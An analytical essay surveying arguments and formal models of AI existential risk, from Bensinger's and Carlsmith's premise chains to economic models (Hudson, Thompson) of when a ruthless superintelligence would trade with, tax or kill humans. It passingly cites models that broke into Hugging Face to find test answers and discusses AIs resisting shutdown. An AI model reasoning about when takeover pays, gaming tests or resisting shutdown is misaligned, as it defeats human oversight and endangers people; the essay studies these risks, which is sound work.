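Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So as people become more confident that a program is very strong, they become more confident that it will win but less confident about its next move. If the same is true of superintelligent AI, critics who want the details of a takeover before they believe in one are asking for something nobody could give them even if the danger were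 real.

This reply is a good answer to someone who dismisses the risk after finding a flaw in one scenario. It is a weaker answer to Cowen's request for a model, because a model does not have to predict each step either. An epidemiologist can use a model to predict how many people will fall ill without predicting who will infect whom.

MIRI's *The Problem* says that the organisation's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. It also says that a theory of intelligence could in principle connect how an AI behaves in training with how it would behave once it could take over, but that nobody is close to having one. On this view, people need a theory to build superintelligence safely, but not to see that building it without one is dangerous.

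### Bensinger's five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of the argument with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, replied with one. Bensinger worked at MIRI but was speaking only for himself. His argument is about AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. In slightly simpler words, it goes:

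1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, provided that they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without breakthroughs in alignment, they will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make these systems capable enough to kill everyone.
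4. If all of this is true and such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

It follows that early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone. Bensinger calls each of the first three premises a "strong default" and admits that someone could accept all three but deny that together they make extinction very likely. He says he could answer by switching to probabilities or by defining "strong default" as strong enough to make premise 4 true. Otherwise, he thinks premise 4 is "fairly obvious at a glance".

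The definition would not help much, because anyone who doubted premise 4 would then doubt the first three instead. Assigning probabilities to the premises is more useful. Suppose someone gives premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 a 90% chance each, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. This argument would support MIRI's 90% only if each premise had a probability of about 97%.

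These figures are minimums, since a disaster could happen even if one premise were false. Bensinger also says that people actually expect ruin because of many lines of evidence, not a neat deduction. But someone can find every premise likely and still be far from certain of the conclusion, which is easy to miss when the premises are worded as a "strong default" instead of given a number.

### Three reasons for not building a model

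Some people defend leaving out the mathematics by saying that the argument is already simple enough. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as calling the disaster "horribly straightforward". If the argument is that simple, equations would only make it harder to read.

The simple argument that competition will favour ruthless AI systems can leave things out. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen pointed out that people don't always want ruthless employees, and that employers can write contracts that make it worthwhile for employees to do what the employer wants. For example, a taxi owner cannot watch a driver all day, but a driver who pays the owner a fixed daily fee and keeps the fares has good reason to work hard. This works best when the driver cares only about average income,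 not the occasional bad day. Cowen suggested that people might get very good results from AI in a similar way, at least for a while.

The arrangement fails if the driver can keep the taxi. MIRI similarly argues that trade between people and superintelligent AI stops when one side gains more by overpowering the other. People likewise stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

So the disagreement is partly about when taking becomes more attractive than trading, and a small model can make that precise. Suppose an AI with no scruples gets 10 units of whatever it values by cooperating, gets 1,000 by taking over, and loses 100 if it tries to take over and fails. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 1,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 10 only when *p* is above 10%. Below that, the AI does better by cooperating, even though it doesn't care about people.

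Those numbers are invented, and another reason for not building a model is that its author can choose numbers that give any answer. If a successful takeover were worth 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the AI would try it with just over a 1% chance of success. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he treats the date as the product of three factors, and people can read only one of them, the growth of computing power, off a graph. Not knowing even one of the three is enough to spoil the prediction. If each of the other two could be ten times larger or smaller than the forecaster's guess, their product could vary by a factor of 10,000. The book's online supplement, in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, adds that a reliable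 trend may not answer the question people care about. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen steadily, but nobody knows at what level an AI could kill everyone.

This is a good reason to distrust a single number from a model, but not to prefer prose, because someone who writes "very likely" has made the same choices without showing them. Even the small model above helps people see what matters. Doubling the penalty for failure raises the chance of success the AI would need from 10% to 17.5%, so it could be worth increasing that penalty.

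The remaining reason comes from a reader of *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, who objected that equations would be a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Friedrich Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, in which he criticised other economists for imitating physics. The reader said that nobody knows which technical paths AI will take or what AI systems would prefer, and that a mathematical model based on almost no knowledge is worse than no model.

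This objection doesn't help Yudkowsky and Soares much, because if people know too little to write down a model, they also know too little to put the chance of doom at 90%. The same reader was just as dismissive of arguments about whether that chance is 1%, 10% or 99%.

### Chimpanzees and ground sloths

Another commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge* defended doing without a model. The commenter imagined someone ten million years ago who warns that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths, and a critic who demands a mathematical model tested against data. (Humans share an ancestor with chimpanzees rather than descending from them, but this does not affect the point.) The two animals live on different continents, a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and apes are not killing more sloths each year. The person warning of the threat could only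 tell speculative stories, such as one in which the apes' descendants invent weapons.

The warning would have been largely right. Giant ground sloths are extinct. Of the 57 known species of plant-eating land mammals weighing about a tonne or more that lived 50,000 years ago, 46 have died out, according to Nautilus. Researchers still debate how much humans and the climate each contributed.

The example shows that a danger can be real even when nobody can model it. But the commenter chose it knowing how it turned out. Ten million years ago, someone could have told an equally good story about clever parrots, dolphins or elephants, and none of them turned out to be a threat to the sloths. So the example doesn't show that warnings of this kind are usually right.

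Ecologists can now model part of what happened. Lima-Ribeiro and Diniz-Filho used predator-prey equations to estimate how long large mammals would survive human hunting, allowing for how many animals the changing climate could support. A much simpler calculation shows how such a model works. If a species can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 5% a year, it shrinks by about 2% a year, and a population of a million falls to one animal in roughly 700 years.

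Someone ten million years ago could have done this calculation without knowing anything about weapons. They could have concluded that large animals were in danger from any predator that killed them even slightly faster than they bred, though not that apes would become that predator. A model of one step can be useful in this way when nobody can model the whole sequence.

### What the analogies support

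People who say that the danger is clear may mean that its *outline* is clear, so that each step towards extinction is possible and makes sense. They may instead mean that extinction is *probable*, or that they can specify the *mechanism* by saying which quantities matter, how these affect one another and what values would lead to disaster. The example of the ground sloths supports only the claim about the outline.

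The lottery and ice cube examples involve extremely probable outcomes, but people are confident about lotteries because they know the odds, and about ice because they have watched it melt many times. In chess, the standard rating formula predicts that a player rated 700 points below an opponent will score 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) of the available points, or less than 2%. The best humans are rated roughly 700 points below the best programs. The formula is a mathematical model that people have tested on a very large number of games. So these easy predictions are based on a tested theory or a long record, which critics say is missing for AI.

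The chess comparison also bears only on whether people could stop an AI that was already working against them. It provides no evidence that AI would work against them. Even with greater skill, a player can lose from a weak enough position. If Stockfish, the best-known chess program, started with only a king and a few pawns, a decent club player would beat it. Kraus similarly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. People start with the factories, armies and computers, and could use other AI systems to watch for signs of trouble. MIRI replies that the real world offers many more possible moves than a chessboard, so people could not foresee every attack. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much more intelligent than people an AI would have to be to overcome their head start.

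An ice cube also melts whatever route its molecules take, but it is much less clear that AI leads to the same outcome whatever path it takes. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter thought that three years with near-human AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely. Another replied that nobody can model this period with much confidence, and compared this uncertainty to MIRI's reasons for talking about "default outcomes". But if the first commenter is even roughly right, nobody can predict the outcome with confidence while ignoring the years before superintelligence.

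Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect this period. In their story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when it finishes training, yet its developers do no real safety testing. Kraus finds this unrealistic. This is a fair criticism of the story, but it doesn't refute the book's main claim, because Yudkowsky and Soares never treated such details as easy to predict.

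Yudkowsky and Soares also use a historical example that supports a stronger claim than they need. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement, describes how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. His colleague Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!", and explained when pressed that he meant a chance of about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that someone can sometimes see a drastic change coming before leading experts do.

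But Szilard had more than an outline, because his mechanism depended on a number that physicists could measure. If each atom that splits causes *k* more to split on average, the reaction grows when *k* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. After 100 rounds, a *k* of 1.1 multiplies the reaction about 14,000 times, while a *k* of 0.9 leaves almost nothing. Physicists could therefore find out, without building a bomb, whether a chain reaction was possible. Nobody has found a similar number for AI takeover, and finding one would persuade critics far more than another analogy would.

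Yudkowsky's record gives little reason to accept the probability on trust. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger and still be right. The book itself includes an easy call that failed. Anyone would have expected the flight attendant Vesna Vulović to die when her plane crashed in 1972, but she survived. One failure doesn't discredit easy calls, but nobody can say how often they fail unless forecasters label them in advance and keep count.

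### When a word changes its meaning

Critics also say that a step in an argument can look obvious because a word changes meaning between premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on unexamined premises and linguistic sleight of hand, and Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the word "power".

The word "want" shows how this could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps, and that training a mind to succeed is training it to want. That is hard to deny in the chess sense of "want". But Stockfish does nothing to stop its opponent from switching off the computer. Yudkowsky himself notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A catastrophe requires an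 AI that wants things in a much broader sense, which includes acting to avoid being switched off.

Bensinger's argument has a similar gap. He counts an AI as having goals if it steers towards outcomes, even if it has several goals, they change over time and they concern only its own mind. This makes it easy to agree that advanced AI will have goals. But he also argues that systems with goals will tend to protect them and will kill everyone if they find an easy and reliable way to do it. An AI with several changing goals has much less reason to protect any one of them.

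MIRI does have an argument that could fill the gap. Long projects in a complicated world keep running into obstacles, so an AI that can finish them must be persistent and good at getting around obstacles. Training AI for such projects could therefore produce the broader kind of wanting. There is some evidence for this in the models that broke into Hugging Face to find a test's answers instead of staying within the test. But this is a claim about what training produces, so it has to be checked by experiment. It is not obvious in the way that it is obvious a chess program wants to win. A formal model would help because its author has to define "goal" once and use that definition in every step.

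### Whether uncertainty favours either side

In 2023 Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and thought society should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which describes the fallacy as reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

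Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship was harmless. Listing 100 things the aliens might want, only one of which is killing everyone, would not justify putting the risk at 1%. The items on the list need not be equally likely, and a more inventive person could lower the estimate just by making the list longer.

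Past cases don't settle the question either. Someone could argue that the risk is near zero because none of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, or that it is near 100% because each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. Alexander thinks that people have to justify choosing one comparison over another, and that Cowen had not done so.

This is a convincing reply to Cowen, but Alexander goes too far when he adds that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Superintelligence might leave everyone dead, people alive but no longer in control, or people still in control. Someone totally uncertain about each of these three outcomes would have to give each one 50%, which adds up to 150%. The probability depends on how people divide up the possibilities, which is the same problem Alexander found with the list of things the aliens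 might want.

It is also a problem for confidence in doom. MIRI rightly says that not knowing the details does not make good outcomes as likely as bad ones, just as a lottery player does not have a 50% chance of winning. It then argues that a good outcome is unlikely because most of the goals an AI could have would be very bad for people. But this works only if training is about as likely to produce one goal as another, and developers choose what to train for, test the result and change it. MIRI's separate reason to expect bad goals is that evolution selected people for having descendants and they ended up loving junk food. Kraus answers that no engineer was watching evolution and correcting it. Most of the case for a high probability of doom depends on who is right about this, and counting possible goals adds little.

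One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* rightly noted that if the future is radically uncertain, extreme pessimists such as Yudkowsky should become more optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they are not radically uncertain, because they have specific reasons to expect disaster. But then their confidence should be no greater than those reasons justify.

They might not need so much confidence. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online supplement, they say their title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Quirk is not persuaded that superintelligent AI would certainly turn on people, but says nobody should build it whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%.

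A clear outline of the danger would be enough if the only choice were between building superintelligence and not building it. But governments also have to compare a ban with less restrictive measures. Suppose the risk is 10%, close monitoring would halve it and a ban would cut it to 1%. The ban would then reduce the risk by 4 percentage points more than monitoring, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that justifies the extra restrictions. If the risk is 90%, monitoring leaves it at 45%, and the case for a ban is overwhelming. To choose well, governments need some idea of how likely disaster is and how much each measure would reduce the risk, which an outline of the danger doesn't provide.

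## Models of the whole path to catastrophe

Cowen asked for a model of the whole process, and a few people have tried to build one. Some split the process into steps and estimate how likely each step is. Economists instead specify an AI's goals and abilities, then work out how it would treat people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By "existential catastrophe" he meant an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, even if people survive it. His argument is about AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

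Multiplying his probabilities for the six premises gives the chance that the whole story happens.

| Premise, in simpler words | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
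| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Such systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise about alignment because developers need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve that. He gave 40% to humanity completely losing power because $1 trillion is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and people might respond effectively after that much damage.

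Both numbers are guesses, and the product depends heavily on them. It would be 21% if both were 80%, and 0.3% if both were 10%. Neither view is obviously unreasonable.

Carlsmith reported that trying low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and that his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had already objected that his 5% estimate was too low, since it meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070.

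Multiplying can also make the answer look more exact than the guesses behind it. *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why* puts one step at 30% but gives the final figure to two decimal places.

### One route or many

Like the figures for Bensinger's argument, Carlsmith's total is a minimum, as he said himself. It leaves out cases such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

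That may be too little. According to a comment on *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, participants in a workshop found that the $1 trillion premise fitted several kinds of takeover badly. An AI might gain resources legally while people hand it more and more power, as in Christiano's scenario, and nobody would see $1 trillion of damage along the way. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the total chance would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

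The number of premises also affects the result. Someone who never assigns more than 80% to any claim about the future will get at most 51% from three premises, 26% from six and 11% from ten, even if all three lists describe the same events. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he chose those numbers to be consistent with the first six, so this was not much of a check. His better reply, in the same forum discussion, was that people can overlook how many things have to happen for a claim to be true if they don't break it into parts.

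Nate Soares thinks many things have to go *right* for people to survive, because many developers are working on advanced AI and any one of them could cause the disaster. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that Carlsmith's breakdown leads people to underestimate the risk, because it focuses on how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they would reach lasting safety.

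The choice of list can change the answer a great deal. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26%. If safety requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 74%. Logic alone doesn't favour either list, and someone with fully consistent beliefs would get the same answer from both. The risk depends on whether the world has more routes to safety or to disaster. People have survived earlier threats by improvising, without meeting a list of conditions set in advance. That seems a fair reason to doubt Soares's version, though a weaker one if a single failure would be permanent.

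Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out four ways in which humanity might survive:

- The science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Disaster requires all four stories to fail. The three philosophers argue that someone would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out a significant risk. But less confidence is needed than that suggests. To bring the risk down to about 1%, each story needs only about a 68% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, because 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01. The failures are probably correlated, though. A race between companies would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time to work on alignment and oversight.

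#### Fault trees

Engineers' standard tool for analyzing an accident that could happen by several routes is the *fault tree*. They put the accident at the top and work down through its possible causes. They multiply the probabilities of causes that must occur together, and add the probabilities when any one cause is enough, counting any overlap only once.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds on earlier fault trees for AI and writes the conditions for a very fast takeover as a formula. In words, it is:

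In one model, catastrophe requires that a superintelligent system exists, that it already knows enough or learns quickly, that it gains control quickly, that this knowledge and control make it capable of catastrophe, and that it quickly misuses this ability.

Suppose the system exists, and knowledge and control would certainly make it capable of catastrophe. To use invented numbers, say it has a 20% chance of knowing enough already, a 25% chance of learning quickly if it doesn't, a 50% chance of then gaining control quickly and a 50% chance of misusing it quickly. The part in the outer brackets comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the total is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%. A model that covered only the case of an AI that has to learn new science would have given 5%.

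Luuk thinks the weak point is learning quickly, at least when it requires physical experiments, because an experiment takes the same time however intelligent the system is. But the formula covers only a takeover within minutes to a couple of weeks, so a disaster that took years would need a different tree.

#### The MTAIR project

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they affect one another. As part of this work, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model whose inputs anyone can change. It includes estimates from AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's argument for Open Philanthropy. Their median estimate was 9.15%, but the estimates varied widely, and a curve fitted to them implies that about one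 expert in ten would give an estimate above 17%. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown at all.

Users who share that reluctance can give Carlsmith's story less weight and rely more on broad comparisons, such as what happened to other species when humans appeared. This sensibly allows for routes to catastrophe that the story leaves out, although users have to invent the weights. The model's developers also wanted to compare Carlsmith's version with one in which survival requires several conditions, but had not yet built the second.

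They did clear up a puzzle about uncertainty. As users make the six inputs less certain, the median risk in the model falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%, which seems to imply that knowing less makes the world safer. The same effect appears with just two premises. If each has a 50% chance, the product is 25%. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median has fallen to 9%, but the average is still 25%, and the average is the one to use in a decision.

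The average does change if the two probabilities rise and fall together. If both are 10% or both are 90%, the average product is 41%. The probabilities of Carlsmith's premises could easily move together, since someone who is wrong about how competent AI developers are will be wrong about several steps at once. The MTAIR model treats its inputs as independent, although its developers say the inputs probably aren't.

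### Hudson's economy

Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems are to seek power, but he doesn't derive this from their goals, as an economist would expect a model to do. In 2024 Rubi Hudson, an AI safety blogger, answered Cowen with *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, which adds one choice to a textbook economy.

The economy has *n* consumers and *m* goods. Nobody makes anything, so people can only trade what they already have. Consumer *i* starts with a positive amount eᵢⱼ of each good *j* and ends up with xᵢⱼ. More of any good always makes a consumer better off, though each extra unit adds no more than the one before. If good *j* has price pⱼ, each consumer chooses the best bundle they can afford:

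maximise uᵢ(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₘ), subject to Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ

The economy is in equilibrium when everyone is doing this and total demand for each good equals total supply. Economists proved long ago that some set of prices makes this happen.

Hudson then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it chooses a number *k*. If *k* = 0, it trades like everyone else. If *k* = 1, it kills all the other consumers and takes their goods. Its budget becomes:

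Σⱼ pⱼx₁ⱼ = (1 − k) Σⱼ pⱼe₁ⱼ + k Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ

The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium gives it higher utility. The proof is short. If the AI kills everyone, it owns all the goods. Some set of prices makes it content to keep exactly those goods, so demand equals supply. Letting others live would not have given it more of any good, so it could not have been better off.

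Suppose there are only two consumers, an AI and a person, and two goods, steel and electricity. The AI starts with 9 units of steel and 1 of electricity, and the person starts with 1 and 9. Each has a utility of √steel + √electricity, so without trade each gets √9 + √1 = 4. Because the example is symmetrical, the two goods have the same price. The AI therefore trades 4 units of steel for 4 of electricity, which leaves both with 5 of each good and raises their utilities to 2√5 ≈ 4.47. If the AI instead kills the person and takes their goods, it has 10 of each and gets 2√10 ≈ 6.32, which is more than it gets from trading.

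Hudson admits that the result is unsurprising and that adding *k* feels almost like cheating. The point was to make people who reject the conclusion say which assumption they reject. Hudson lists three likely objections, each to a different part of the model.

The objection that AI won't be able to kill everyone concerns *k*. Hudson assumes that the AI can do so, with no loss to itself and no chance of failure. If failure left the AI in the example with nothing, it would try only if its chance of success were above 71%, because 4.47 / 6.32 ≈ 0.71. The model has only one AI, so it leaves out the possibility that other AI systems would keep a dangerous one in check, as economists often expect. Hudson thinks that if several AI systems each wanted to kill people, they would find a way to cooperate and divide the goods.

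Another objection is that developers will choose a safe goal. The theorem assumes that the AI's utility depends only on the goods it gets, not on people's lives, and always rises with more goods. It therefore doesn't prove Hudson's claim that killing everyone is the best choice for "most utility functions". An AI whose utility stopped rising once it had enough goods might have no reason to kill. Hudson is optimistic about building such systems but worries that more ambitious ones would outcompete them.

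The remaining objection is that the formal model assumes the AI chooses the option that maximises a utility function, and language models don't do this. Hudson replied that companies had good reasons to build agents that search for the best option. Companies have since built many capable agents, but an agent can finish long tasks without one fixed utility function.

#### If living people make things

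The model assumes that nobody produces anything. This may be its most important assumption, but Hudson doesn't list it. One reader pointed out that the AI might get more by letting people live and work.

Suppose the AI and the person in the example receive the same supplies every year, but the person has to be alive to produce theirs. If the AI trades, it gets 4.47 a year. If it kills the person, it gets 6.32 in the first year and only 4 in each later year. Over five years, trading gives it 22.36 in total and killing gives it 22.32. An AI that cares equally about every year and expects to last at least five years will therefore let the person live, even though it doesn't care about them.

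But if the AI can produce the person's share itself after killing them, it gets 6.32 every year and the original result holds again. So the result depends heavily on whether an AI with the power to kill everyone could also replace them.

### Thompson's ruthless but patient ruler

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Hudson's. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, also models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Cowen shared the paper on Marginal Revolution (*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, 2025) as a contribution to serious modelling, and complained that people who warn of doom were still "dropping the ball". But Thompson doesn't test his model against data either.

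In the simplest version, a government can punish theft. The AI trades as long as punishing it would cost people less than letting it steal. Thompson then makes the AI too strong for anyone to punish, and people can't escape from it. The AI can seize everything, which brings it *S* this year but only *s* in each later year, because people stop producing zinc that they expect to lose. Or it can tax them, which brings it a steady *T*. If the AI values a unit of zinc next year at δ units today, taxing is at least as good when:

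T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 60/95, or about 0.63. Thompson expects a digital system to be more patient than that, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He adds that designing AI to care only about the short term, as some researchers suggest for safety, could therefore backfire.

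Thompson also considers people who can flee to a rival AI that takes less. The same formula then applies, with *s* lower because people have left. In his bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance, so there is little to steal. But the AI's only options in this case are to steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, so the model doesn't cover forced labor.

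He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. That conclusion depends on *s* being smaller than *T*. If the AI could bring in 60 a year by clearing people off the land and running the mines with robots, taxing them would be better for it only if δ were at least 60/40 = 1.5. But δ is always below 1, so the AI would clear people off the land however patient it was.

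Thompson replies that even if the AI is better at everything, it may prefer to leave zinc to people and spend its own time on harder work. This shows that people could make something the AI wants, but not that their output would be worth the land and energy they use. MIRI makes the same point with horses, which could still pull carts after people had cars.

Thompson and Carlsmith also use different standards for catastrophe. In Thompson's model, people have avoided the worst outcome if they are taxed forever by an AI they can never remove, and he says the same reasoning covers slavery. Carlsmith would say humanity had permanently lost power, and he is 95% sure that this would be an existential catastrophe. So even if Thompson is right, he gives people reason to worry less about extinction but not much less about losing control.

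### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones, who had already modelled how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth, takes up a more practical question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. The person solves:

maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, subject to c + x = y

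Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life, which β discounts because it comes later. The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as spending rises. (This δ is unrelated to Thompson's.) The best plan is to spend on reducing the risk until the last dollar does only as much good as it would through ordinary consumption.

Jones's main inputs are:

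- a 1% chance of extinction, once, at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything
- half of that risk being impossible to remove at any price
- a whole year of GDP (everything the economy produces) being enough to remove half of the rest
- a value of $10 million for an average American's remaining life, about what US agencies use
- no value for future generations

With these numbers, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is this high because, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in 2020 in response to COVID, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%, although Jones doesn't think that 4% was necessarily the right amount.

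Jones chose the 1% risk as a conservative figure after looking at expert opinion, so it is an input to the model, not a result. Doubling it raises the best spending to 23.2% of GDP, halving it lowers the best spending to 8.3%, and at 0.1% the best spending is zero. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk from 0% to 2% along with other inputs. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Letting the risk go as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

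The AI experts' average forecast in the 2022 forecasting tournament comes to a risk of about 0.4% per decade, and at that risk Jones's formula gives an optimal spending level of 5% or 6% of GDP. The superforecasters' average comes to about 0.05% per decade, and the optimal level falls to zero. Jones's model can't determine which group's forecast is better.

The effect of spending is just as uncertain. Nobody knows what share of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, or whether researchers could use even 1% of GDP well. If money were only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, his approximate formula would again recommend spending nothing.

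Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), do derive one step towards losing control. They argue that high-level decisions, such as those of managers, politicians and generals, would hold back the economy as long as people made them. The explosive growth that some economists expect from AI would therefore require AI to take over those decisions too. The argument is useful because it connects the growth that companies want with the loss of control that people fear. But people could hand over decisions willingly, and the result would still depend on what the AI wanted. Like Jones, they have to assume the risk of extinction after that point instead of deriving it.

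### Finding the disagreement

Models have helped settle arguments in other fields. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the example of a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. It involved 22 organisations, including oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen. After a model led them to discuss specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 agreed on a plan, and California made it law.

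The economic models of AI could help in a similar way. Hudson and Thompson both describe an AI that is ruthless and too strong to stop. They disagree about what it would do mainly because Thompson assumes that living people are worth more to it than the resources they use. Whether that assumption is true is a much narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone, and economists could start to answer it by studying how quickly machines are replacing people in mining, farming and manufacturing.

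But engineers can estimate the cost of removing an oil platform, whereas nobody can yet measure the chance that an AI that behaves well in training will seek power afterwards. Carlsmith had to guess that chance. Multiplying his guess by five others showed how much the final estimate depended on it, without giving any more reason to believe it.

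## Whether AI research speeds itself up

The first link in the chain has more mathematics and data behind it than any other. AI companies use AI in their research, so better AI should make the research faster, and faster research should produce better AI. This loop could keep accelerating or gradually fade, depending on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

A reader who replied to Cowen's 2023 challenge gave an example of each. In the computer game Factorio, players build mining machines and use the ore to build more, so the number of machines grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. The other example was a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a computer can run. A good compiler also makes the result more efficient, so using it to recompile its own code produces a better compiler, but after a few rounds there is almost nothing left to gain.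 The reader offered $300 for a model of how much extra power AI would get from the resources put into improving it.

### The simplest model

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a toy example in which AI does all AI research, the supply of chips is fixed, and one AI writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

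Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the first, and four AIs need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows down. If the next doubling instead takes three papers, two AIs finish it in 1.5 months, and if each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the number of AIs doing it.

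Economists express this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as good.

Let *I* be the total research done so far. The quality of the software is then proportional to I^r. With a fixed supply of chips, so is the number of AI researchers, and they add to *I* in proportion to their number. In suitable units, this gives:

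dI/dt = I^r

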